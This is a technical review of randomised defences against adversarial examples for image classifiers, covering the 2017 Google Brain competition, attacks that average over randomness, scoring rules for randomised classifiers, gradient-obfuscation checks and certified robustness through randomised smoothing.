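*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017 between independently built attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 new photographs of ImageNet classes, then ran every defence on the results. For each batch of 100 photographs, they randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels on the change to any pixel value (an l-infinity limit). Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

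A defence's score was the share of adversarial images it labelled correctly, averaged over all the attacks. Teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks, including 65 targeted ones. The points awarded correspond to 145 attacks on 5,000 images each, so about eleven attacks probably dropped out because they crashed or ran out of time.

Xie and colleagues put random resizing and padding in front of a public Inception-ResNet-v2 that had been through ensemble adversarial training. For the competition they made three changes:

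- They resized each photograph to between 310 and 330 pixels, instead of starting at 299. This leaves 3,794 patterns instead of 12,528.
- They averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns.
- They mirrored the image with probability one half for each pattern.

The entry scored 0.924 and came second. The same network alone, which the organisers had included as a baseline, scored 0.773 and came 56th. The additions therefore removed about two thirds of the network's errors. They also raised the median time per batch from 17 to 126 seconds.

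The table compares the entry with the baseline and the other leading defences whose methods are known. The last column gives each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Rank | Main method | Average score | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural network that removes adversarial noise | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Several transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation and zooming | 91.5% | 26.7% |
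| 4 | Median filter and several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | Adversarially trained network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

An average over so many attacks is a poor measure of how a defence would do against a determined opponent, because it includes many weak attacks. Against the attack that worked best on it, the entry classified only a quarter of the images correctly. The best worst-case score in the contest, 53.6%, came from a defence that ranked 24th.

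The ranking also doesn't show that randomness made the difference. The entry differs from the baseline in its averaging, flips and enlargement as well as its random choices, and Xie and colleagues didn't enter a version with 30 fixed patterns. The fourth-placed defence used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window and involves no randomness. It scored only 1.2 points less, though it also had the advantage of several networks.

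Attackers did not know which defences they would face and could not query them, but they had the weights of many networks that defenders were likely to use. The top two attack teams both included Xie and colleagues' base network among their targets. This made the contest close to a white-box test for the baseline. For Xie and colleagues' entry, it resembled the vanilla scenario in their own tests, where the attacker knows the network but not the layers in front of it.

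In the official results, the winning attack fooled the bare network on 93.0% of images and the entry on 43.2%. The layers clearly disrupted examples made without them in mind. The attackers had little reason to plan for the layers, since their scores depended on average success against all the defences.

### Turning the defence into an attack

One competitor, Sangxia Huang, had already used random transformations to attack. His attack, which came second, averaged gradients over several networks and a few small random distortions of the image, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. It fooled every defence counted in the scoring on at least 34.1% of images. The winning attack had a slightly higher average success rate, but fooled one defence on only 13.6% of images. The two attacks differed in other ways too, so the distortions may not fully explain Huang's better worst-case result.

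Xie and colleagues' input diversity attack of 2018 uses their own defence's transformation for the same purpose. To keep an iterative attack from overfitting to the network it is attacking, they applied random resizing and padding as it ran. Each step is

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(T(x_n),\, y)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Clip keeps the image within the budget. With probability p, T resizes and pads the image at random, and otherwise it leaves the image alone.

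Xie and colleagues point out that, unlike EOT, their method doesn't average over random draws at each step. A stronger version adds momentum, so each step follows a running sum of the gradients so far. In their settings, the sum weights old and new gradients equally, so later steps combine gradients from many draws, which is similar to averaging over them.

The basic iterative attack, using only Inception-v3 as its source and changing each pixel by at most 15 levels, fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time. Input diversity raised this to 35.5%, and adding momentum raised it to 63.9%. Success against Inception-v3 stayed at 99.9% for all three attacks. Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool from a single source. The attack with both input diversity and momentum fooled the competition's baseline network only 7.0% of the time.

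They then rebuilt the top three competition defences and attacked them using eight source networks and the competition's budgets. These are the shares of images on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | First place | Random resizing and padding | Third place | Bare network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 96.4% |
| With input diversity | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 90.7% |
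| With momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 95.4% |
| With both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 92.4% |

The defence that had averaged 92.4% in the contest now classified only about 30% of images correctly. The attack presumably benefited from using nearly the same transformation as the defence, but it gained almost as much against the third-placed entry. Xie and colleagues describe that entry's transformations as significantly different from theirs, although shifting and zooming are similar to padding and resizing.

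The 69.8% result isn't fully black-box, because the eight source networks included the one inside the entry. In a separate test, the attacker used six other networks as sources, and the full attack fooled the network without its random layers only 39.4% of the time, even with a budget of 15 levels. An attacker without the weights therefore fooled the undefended network less often than an attacker with them fooled the randomised one. The tests used different images and budgets, but the gap is large enough to suggest that hiding the weights protected this network more than the random layers did. Xie and colleagues did not test the entry with its own network left out of the sources.

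### Why noise disrupts queries

A query attack needs no other network. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends an image and receives a score or probability for every class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label and usually needs many more queries.

With scores, an attacker can estimate a slope by comparing two nearby images. For a direction u and a small distance h,

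$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + hu) - L(x - hu)}{2h}.$$

Doing this separately for every value in a 299-by-299 colour image would take 536,406 queries. Attacks save queries by testing only some of the pixels or by changing many at once in a random direction. The Square attack changes a random square patch and keeps the change if the loss moves in the direction the attacker wants, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

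All these methods depend on small differences, which makes them sensitive to noise. Suppose each answer carries independent noise with standard deviation s. The two noises don't cancel when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, and dividing by the small distance 2h magnifies them. If the attacker averages k answers at each point, the variance of the error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}) = \frac{s^2}{2kh^2}.$$

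Averaging k estimates divides the variance by k but takes k times as many queries, so halving the typical error requires four times as many. A larger h also reduces the error, but the loss may curve over the longer distance.

Suppose the true loss differs by 0.01 between two images and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so an attacker who compares single answers will pick the wrong image 36% of the time. Averaging ten answers for each image reduces this to 13%, and averaging 100 makes mistakes very rare. A small amount of noise can therefore disrupt an attack while hardly ever changing the classifier's label, but an attacker can overcome it by averaging more queries.

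Randomness can help more against an attacker who cannot see the model than against one who can. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to the probabilities a classifier returned. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attacker overcame the noise by averaging a small number of samples. But the noise significantly reduced the success rate of ZOO, a query attack that estimates slopes pixel by pixel, even when the attacker averaged samples and took twice as many steps.

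They also argue that averaging leaves an error because the attack's loss uses logarithms. For a probability p and noise of standard deviation σ, the average logarithm of the noisy probability is too low by about σ²/(2p²). They are right if the attacker averages the losses. But an attacker who averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm also divides this error by k, so it shouldn't be a lasting obstacle.

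Their rule for choosing a safe amount of noise contains a mistake. If the top class leads another by δ, the chance that noise reverses their order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Khan and colleagues divide by the variance, 2σ², where the formula needs the standard deviation. For a lead of 0.5 and a target error of 1%, their rule allows σ = 0.33, which would actually reverse the order 14% of the time. They also measured test accuracy directly, and those measurements don't depend on the formula.

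### How noise holds up against averaging

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares several places to add noise. Input noise changes the pixels, feature noise changes values inside the network, and output noise changes the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities.

The main tests on CIFAR-10 used an 18-layer ResNet, an l-infinity budget of 12.75 levels and up to 10,000 queries. Without a defence, the Square attack always succeeded and needed 115 queries on average. Its success rate fell to 79.0% with input noise of 0.02, 70.9% with feature noise and 66.2% with output noise. The input noise lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and the other two lowered it by less than one point.

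The benefit depended heavily on the attack. The same input noise lowered the success rate to 60.3% for SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each gradient value, but only to 88.4% for NES, which combines 30 random samples in each gradient estimate. Combining samples averages out some of the noise, which may be why the noise affected NES less.

Their own defence, random logit scaling, multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. If the original probabilities of two classes are p₁ and p₂, the new ones satisfy

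$$\frac{p_1'}{p_2'} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^m.$$

A class that is twice as likely as another appears 1.4 times as likely when m is 0.5, and about a thousand times as likely when m is 10. The ranking of the classes never changes, so clean accuracy stays the same. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, the defence reduced the Square attack's success to 43.1%.

Dashtbani and colleagues then let the Square attack average k answers at every step. The tests with k up to 10 allowed 1,000 steps and used 2,000 images, and the rest used 1,000 images. The table gives the attack's success rates.

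| Defence | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

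Averaging removed most of the protection from all three kinds of noise. Input noise did worst, with only 3% of attacks failing at k = 25. The attacks that succeeded against it still needed 1,264 queries on average, about eleven times as many as without a defence. That increase might be useful to a service that limits or monitors queries.

The decline after k = 25 for input noise probably occurs because the attacker runs out of steps before finding an adversarial example. The paper limits all its tests to 10,000 queries, which allows only 100 steps at k = 100. The decline therefore doesn't mean that more averaging helps the defender.

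The figures in the k = 1 column may be too low. In another of the paper's tests, the Square attack succeeded against input noise of 0.01 on 76.1% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 56.8% here. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Logit scaling held up better than noise, but the results don't support all of the paper's claims for it. The ordinary Square attack's success rates against it hardly rose between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, which Dashtbani and colleagues take as a sign of "genuine robustness". Yet for the widest range of m, averaging 25 answers raised the success rate from 46.2% to 75.7%, apparently within the same 10,000 queries. The ordinary attack had levelled off because its use of queries was inefficient. Dashtbani and colleagues do acknowledge that an attacker with enough repeated answers could remove the effect of the randomness.

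An attacker may not need to average out the randomness in logit scaling. In the paper's threat model, the classifier returns the scaled logits, and multiplying every logit by the random factor m leaves the ratios between their differences unchanged. When m is 10, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 40, 20 and 10, but the gap between first and second place is still two thirds of the gap between first and third. An attack that minimises this ratio would cancel the randomness with a single query. The paper's adaptive tests of logit scaling rely on averaging instead, so they may considerably overstate how well the defence would do against an attacker who knows how it works.

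### Replacing noise with a consistent error

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, which shares an author with the logit scaling paper, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) accept that averaging defeats random defences and propose a deterministic one. For each query, it computes the true gradient, then returns false probabilities chosen to suggest a different direction, without changing the top label. An attacker who repeats the query gets the same false probabilities, so averaging doesn't help. The method aims to keep the total change in the probabilities within 0.5, but on 1,000 ImageNet images the change averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25.

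With only 1,000 queries and no averaging, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images against this method, compared with 47.3% against logit scaling, 64.1% against output noise and 80.5% against input noise.

Javeri and colleagues compared their method, gradient confusion, with logit scaling and AAA, an earlier method that also distorts the scores without randomness. The tests used ImageNet and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and averaged ten answers at each step. They also tried the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. For the more successful of the two attacks in each case, they report success rates of 30.1% against gradient confusion, 36.2% against logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA. They did not repeat the averaging test on input, feature or output noise.

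Elsewhere in the paper, the ordinary Square attack succeeded against their method 33.8% of the time on the same network, so 30.1% isn't the worst case. The higher rate is unsurprising, because averaging identical answers only wastes queries. The method's remaining lead over logit scaling is 2.4 points on 1,000 images, which is small enough to be chance.

Their measurements of gradient direction also leave the mechanism uncertain. Over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images, the false direction differed from the true one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees. For small steps, an attacker following a gradient that was off by 28 degrees would still make 88% of the progress made by following the true gradient. The angles were larger on some ImageNet photographs, often around 50 degrees, which would reduce the progress to 64%.

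Logit scaling and gradient confusion protect only the scores. Neither changes the predicted label, so any image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. They therefore do not defend against the transferred examples that dominated the 2017 competition, or against query attacks that use only labels.

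## How should the accuracy of a randomised classifier be measured?

An ordinary classifier gives an attacked image the same label every time, so one run shows whether it classifies the image correctly. A randomised classifier may label the same image correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, so its measured accuracy depends on how the tester combines the results.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image, and the classifier now labels it correctly on 70% of random draws. The table gives the chance that this image counts as correct under four scoring rules, with two other images for comparison.

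| Scoring rule | Image right on 95% of draws | Right on 70% | Right on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Majority vote of 101 draws | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Ten draws, all must be right | 59.9% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| Ten draws, at least one must be right | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

If every attacked image had a 70% chance of being classified correctly on each run, a paper could report a robust accuracy of 3%, 70% or 100% for the same classifier under the same attack.

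Each rule suits a different threat. Scoring one draw models an attacker who gets a single attempt at a classifier that answers once. A majority vote models a classifier that combines many draws itself. Retrying hardly helps the attacker in that case, because the vote nearly always gives the same result. Requiring ten right answers models an attacker who can submit an image to an upload filter ten times and needs the filter to be wrong only once.

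Under the last rule, the attack has to work on all ten draws. Few real attackers need that, so a defender who used this rule would overstate the defence's robustness. The rule makes more sense for someone demonstrating an attack, because nobody can then attribute the result to a lucky draw.

Testers should use the same rule for clean images as for adversarial ones. With random resizing and padding, Inception-v3 classified 97.3% of clean images correctly on a single draw. If every clean image had that same chance of being classified correctly on each draw, only 76% would be classified correctly ten times in a row.

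### Which rules did the papers use?

Xie and colleagues averaged the scores from three runs, each using one random draw. This average has the same expected value as the score from a single run but varies less. Their competition entry instead averaged predictions over 30 randomisation patterns. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the outputs of several runs for stochastic activation pruning (SAP), and Prakash and colleagues took a majority vote over ten runs for pixel deflection.

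When Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing and padding, they used the rule most generous to the defence, which counts an attack as successful only if all ten answers for an image are wrong. Their 0.0% accuracy therefore means that none of the 10,000 answers, ten for each of 1,000 images, was right. On their weakened copy of SAP, they reported 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and "below 10%" when an attack had to succeed on all ten draws.

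Liu and colleagues averaged 50 draws for random self-ensemble. They counted an image as correct if the network labelled the original correctly and the Carlini-Wagner attack found no adversarial example within a distortion limit. It is unclear what counts as finding one when the network is randomised. If a single wrong answer during thousands of steps is enough, some images will fail by chance, and the reported accuracy will be too low. The main text doesn't give the number of draws used for this check.

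### How many draws does an attack need?

An attacker who averages too few gradients makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Dhillon and colleagues' results for SAP show how large the error can be. Their paper includes an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step, although Athalye and colleagues wrote that SAP had been tested with only a single gradient step. With a budget of 4 levels out of 255, the iterative attack left SAP with 76.7% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning left it with 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to iterative attacks on SAP being noisy and computationally demanding.

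The one-step tests averaged 100 gradients by default and up to 1,000. Accuracy kept falling as the number of gradients rose, while computing time increased from about 0.6 hours to about 6 hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors.

The number of draws needed depends on the defence, because the gradient varies more from draw to draw in some defences than in others. A tester can therefore keep raising the number until accuracy stops falling. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) did this in *Stochastic Security* for a defence that changes each image in 1,500 small steps before an ordinary network classifies it. Each step moves the image towards ones to which a separate model gives a higher probability, then adds Gaussian noise.

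The attack on this defence reached nearly full strength at 20 to 30 draws per step. Hill and colleagues used 15 in their main test, because one pass over the CIFAR-10 test images already took about two and a half days on four graphics cards. They reported 54.9% accuracy with a budget of 8 levels, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training. The 54.9% is probably a little too high, though restarting the attack five times may partly make up for using fewer draws.

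A curve that levels off shows that the average gradient has settled, but not that it points in a useful direction. Hill and colleagues computed their gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), treating all 1,500 steps as if they left the image unchanged. If that approximation is poor, extra draws only estimate a poor direction more precisely. The corrected attack on SAP succeeded by following the gradient of the unpruned network instead.

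### How many draws does it take to confirm a success?

Too few draws can also make a classifier look *less* robust than it is, if the tester counts lucky errors as successful attacks. Hill and colleagues therefore argue that a tester should score the average prediction,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_h),$$

where T(x) is the randomly transformed image, f gives the network's class scores, and x̂₁ to x̂_H are H separate draws of T(x). The classifier F is not random at all, and with enough draws a tester can estimate it as precisely as needed.

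Suppose the true average gives the right label, but an average over ten draws has a 2% chance of giving a wrong one. A tester who checks the label at each of 50 attack steps and stops at the first error will record a successful attack 64% of the time, even if the attack has had no effect. Hill and colleagues found that many images had varying labels when they averaged about 10 draws, but were consistently labelled correctly with about 150. Their attack used 15 draws to look for possible successes, then checked each one with 150. They suspect that a few of the successes in very long attacks were still due to chance.

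Averaging over many draws is the right way to test whether a perturbation has changed the average prediction. It is less suitable for a classifier that uses fewer draws in practice, because errors caused by unlucky draws still count, and an attacker who can retry will exploit them. Averaging 150 draws of this defence takes 225,000 steps per image, which few services would pay for. Accuracy measured with the number of draws they actually use would be more relevant to them.

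Athalye and colleagues sensibly recommend running many attacks and keeping the best result for each image, but the same kind of luck can make the attacks look more successful than they are. If five perturbations each have a 10% chance of causing an error, at least one will cause an error 41% of the time. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best perturbation on one set of random draws and scoring it on another.

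### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative attack is stronger, so if it does worse, its search has probably become stuck.
- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** Extra knowledge should not make an attacker less successful.
- **Unbounded attacks don't always succeed.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can eventually fool any classifier.
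- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Success should rise clearly when the attacker can change the image more.

In Xie and colleagues' 21-pattern attack, even one-step FGSM with a budget of 2 pixel levels reduced the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 more than the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack did. This appears to be a sign of obfuscated gradients, because iterative attacks are normally stronger than one-step attacks.

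But the two attacks aren't directly comparable, because FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget while Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The usual explanation, that the search gets stuck, doesn't fit either, since Carlini-Wagner nearly always fooled the fixed target network.

The budget sign is also present, but in the networks without the random layers, so randomness can't be the cause. Against FGSM, Inception-v3 scored about the same whether the budget was 2, 5 or 10 levels, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as the budget grew. For the adversarially trained network, a likely cause is the misleading gradient that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found in 2017 in networks trained on one-step attacks. With the random layers added, larger budgets did lower accuracy when the attacker ignored those layers.

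The other signs are harder to check. Xie and colleagues ran no random search, and all their attackers had the network's weights, so there is no true black-box comparison. The closest comparison is between an attacker who ignores the random layers and one who plans for a single pattern. Against the adversarially trained network, the second, better-informed attacker did slightly worse with all five attack settings, which suggests that the attack made poor use of the extra information. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool rarely fooled the defended networks in these two scenarios, even though they have no fixed distortion limit. However, both attacks stopped as soon as they fooled the target model.

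The tables give good reasons for suspicion, but they don't identify the random layers as the cause. The strongest evidence that the layers are the cause is that the attack improved when it targeted 21 patterns instead of one, which suggested that targeting more would improve it further.

### A defence that passed the checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs of gradient obfuscation may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that still used the list as a test for defences to pass. Its counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), a defence that showed none of the five signs according to its own authors.

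Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI, using adversarial training in both cases. They tested a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000. The attack was ten-step PGD with five restarts, and the averaged version used 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. These are the results for PNI's default form:

| Network and budget | No noise, clean | No noise, PGD | PNI, clean | PNI, PGD | PNI, averaged PGD |
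|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2 levels | 82.9% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4 levels | 78.1% | 50.9% | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2 levels | 71.6% | 42.3% | 73.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4 levels | 65.0% | 27.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

In all 16 tested combinations of network, budget and type of noise, PNI beat the noise-free network under ordinary PGD but lost to it under averaged PGD. The researchers conclude that hidden gradients were the main source of PNI's apparent robustness, and that testers should add an averaged attack to the checks.

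They also describe the noise as harmful to robustness, which is less certain. Clean accuracy was higher with PNI in all 16 cases, so the noise may simply have raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, which is the usual trade-off. One possible reason is that the noise weakened the attack used in training, so the networks learned from easier adversarial examples.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the PNI paper's account of the five checks and didn't repeat them all on their own networks. A defence could pass these checks and still be weak, because they detect attacks that have clearly broken down. If noise only makes each step less efficient, PGD can still beat FGSM and improve with a larger budget, while finding far fewer adversarial examples than it should.

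### Attacks designed for the defence

By 2020, most authors were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences, nearly all already tested this way, and found stronger attacks on every one. They call randomised defences "notoriously difficult to evaluate", partly because most attacks assume that the classifier doesn't change.

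One of the thirteen, mixup inference, blends each image with others chosen at random. In the version they attacked, the other images come from different predicted classes. The classifier makes 15 blends, each 60% the original image and 40% another, and averages the class scores. Blending reduces the perturbation to 60% of its size, and the large shift towards another image was meant to disrupt what was left.

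On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, the adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without mixup. With mixup, it scored 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the blending and about 57% against the original paper's adaptive attack. That attack generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged their perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues point out that averaging the results of weak attacks is unlikely to produce a strong one.

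They instead computed the gradient through all 15 blends at once, with new images at every step, and ran PGD for 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network without mixup. They expected more steps or restarts to lower it further. They say they didn't need expectation over transformation (EOT), but a gradient through the average of 15 random blends already accounts for 15 draws.

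Restarting an attack many times does not replace averaging its gradients over random draws either. ME-Net, another of the thirteen, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. The original evaluation used many restarts but computed each gradient from one draw. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 draws per step, which reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone achieves on the same type of network.

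They then attacked ME-Net's network without its random preprocessing and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Much of the remaining 15% therefore seems to come from how the network was trained. Any randomised defence is worth testing this way, because a score for the whole system combines the effects of the noise and the training.

### What a result should include

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an l-infinity budget of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. For a randomised classifier, the claim should also state how many random draws are used for each prediction and each gradient, and how the classifier combines the resulting outputs. Hill and colleagues report all of these.

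The 2026 papers on random logit scaling and gradient confusion also tested query attackers who average over the randomness. The logit scaling tests used a fixed query limit, which shows what an attacker can do in practice with 10,000 queries. To measure how much protection remains once the noise has averaged out, testers should keep the number of steps fixed while increasing the number of queries.

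## Can random noise give a guarantee?

Robust accuracy measured with an attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change to a particular image within a stated distance alters the label. Random noise can provide such proofs, using a method that developed from a simple voting scheme without them.

### Voting over a region

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, first took an image of the digit 0 and made adversarial examples for each of the nine wrong labels. They then sampled 10,000 random points around each adversarial example, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. For most of the adversarial examples, the network labelled the majority of these points 0.

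Region-based classification defends a network by sampling points from a box around each image and returning the label the network gives most often. The box is enlarged until any further increase would bring accuracy on clean images below that of the ordinary network. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks always succeeded against the undefended networks, but against region-based classification they succeeded less than 20% of the time on handwritten digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

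For these attacks, Cao and Gong made adversarial examples on the ordinary network and tested whether they transferred. They did not optimise against the vote itself, which has no usable gradient. Their adapted attack lengthened the finished perturbation, and doubling its length raised the highest success rate on digits to 64%. According to *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), He and colleagues later evaded the defence with low-distortion examples, found by searching for a change that still fooled the network at several nearby points.

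### A bound from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, a way to prove that a noisy classifier is robust. Differential privacy is a standard for computing results from a database without revealing any individual record. The computation adds enough noise that altering one record hardly changes the probability of any result. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

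Let A be the noisy classifier, x the image and x′ any image within the permitted distance. Differential privacy requires that, for every set S of possible outputs,

$$P(A(x) \in S) \le e^{\tau} P(A(x') \in S) + \delta,$$

where τ and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. Class scores lie between 0 and 1, and the average of such a score is the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the inequality at every threshold therefore gives the same bound for the average score of class k:

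$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] \le e^{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}[A_k(x')] + \delta.$$

An attacker can thus lower the top class's average score only so far, and raise another's only so far. The label cannot change if

$$\mathbb{E}[A_k(x)] > e^{2\tau} \max_{i \ne k} \mathbb{E}[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^{\tau})\,\delta.$$

To protect against changes of l2 length L, Gaussian noise added to the pixels needs a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · L/τ, where τ is at most 1.

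Later computation cannot undo differential privacy, so the noise can be added to the image or after an early layer, as long as no connection bypasses the noise. If the noise is added after a layer, the designer must also limit how much that layer can magnify a change to the image. Otherwise, training would make the layer's output larger until the noise no longer mattered.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and can certify at a given distance. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PixelDP reached a certified accuracy of about 60% for l2 changes up to 0.1, but it lowered clean accuracy by about nine percentage points.

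Random self-ensemble (RSE) is very similar to Lecuyer and colleagues' method, since it also trains with noise layers and averages several draws at test time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but say they believe robustness has more to do with regularisation and ensembles than with differential privacy. They add that their paper was public first, which the dates support. However, their explanation does not make RSE a different kind of method, because noise that meets the privacy condition gives the guarantee whatever its designers intended. In practice, the main difference is that Lecuyer and colleagues calculated how much noise a given distance requires, while Liu and colleagues chose their noise levels by experiment.

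### The largest radius that the votes can prove

PixelDP's bound is loose, so it understates how robust the classifier is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) tightened it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small change to an image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, and the distribution of the resulting labels can't shift by more than that. They calculated the smallest shift that could make a different class the most likely, and used it to find a distance within which no change to the image can alter the prediction.

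Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit. Randomised smoothing takes any base classifier and returns the label it gives most often to copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the vote cannot change within an l2 radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

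The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Suppose there are only two classes. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, and the base classifier labels 90% of the cloud correctly. When an attacker changes the image, the cloud moves. The attacker gains most if the wrongly labelled 10% lies as far as possible in the direction of movement, because the cloud's density rises by the largest factor there. For Gaussian noise, this worst-case region is everything beyond a plane at right angles to the movement.

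That plane must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original image to cut off exactly 10% of the cloud. If the image moves 0.3 towards it, the correct share falls from 90% to about 75%. At 0.64 the cloud is centred on the plane and the vote is tied. With any other arrangement of errors, the correct share falls no faster. A base classifier could have exactly this flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

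Here are the radii that the three guarantees give for the same noise and probabilities, with the best choice of τ and δ for PixelDP:

| Guarantee | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.20 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.64 |

The theorem concerns the exact probabilities, which are not random. Random draws only estimate them. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust under attack as smoothing with random noise.

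### How large is a radius of 0.64?

Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels out of 255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers such an even change only up to about 3 levels. To certify 1.74 with the same noise, the base classifier would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly. This is hard because the noise has a typical length of about 28. An image without a certificate at 1.74 may still be safe against perturbations of that length, since the certificate is only a lower limit on the safe radius.

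The mismatch grows with image size. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by about a third of one level. The certificate is more useful against concentrated changes. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an l2 change of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels each.

Other noise distributions suit other norms. Li and colleagues used Laplace noise instead of Gaussian to prove an l1 guarantee, which covers changes whose sizes add up to no more than a set limit. Lecuyer and colleagues extended their method to l-infinity changes, but found that a practical defence would need tighter bounds.

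### Why the two main defences came without certificates

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing guarantees in general terms as limits based on the distance between two distributions of randomised inputs. Adding Gaussian noise to two similar images produces distributions that overlap heavily, so even the worst possible base classifier must treat the two images somewhat alike.

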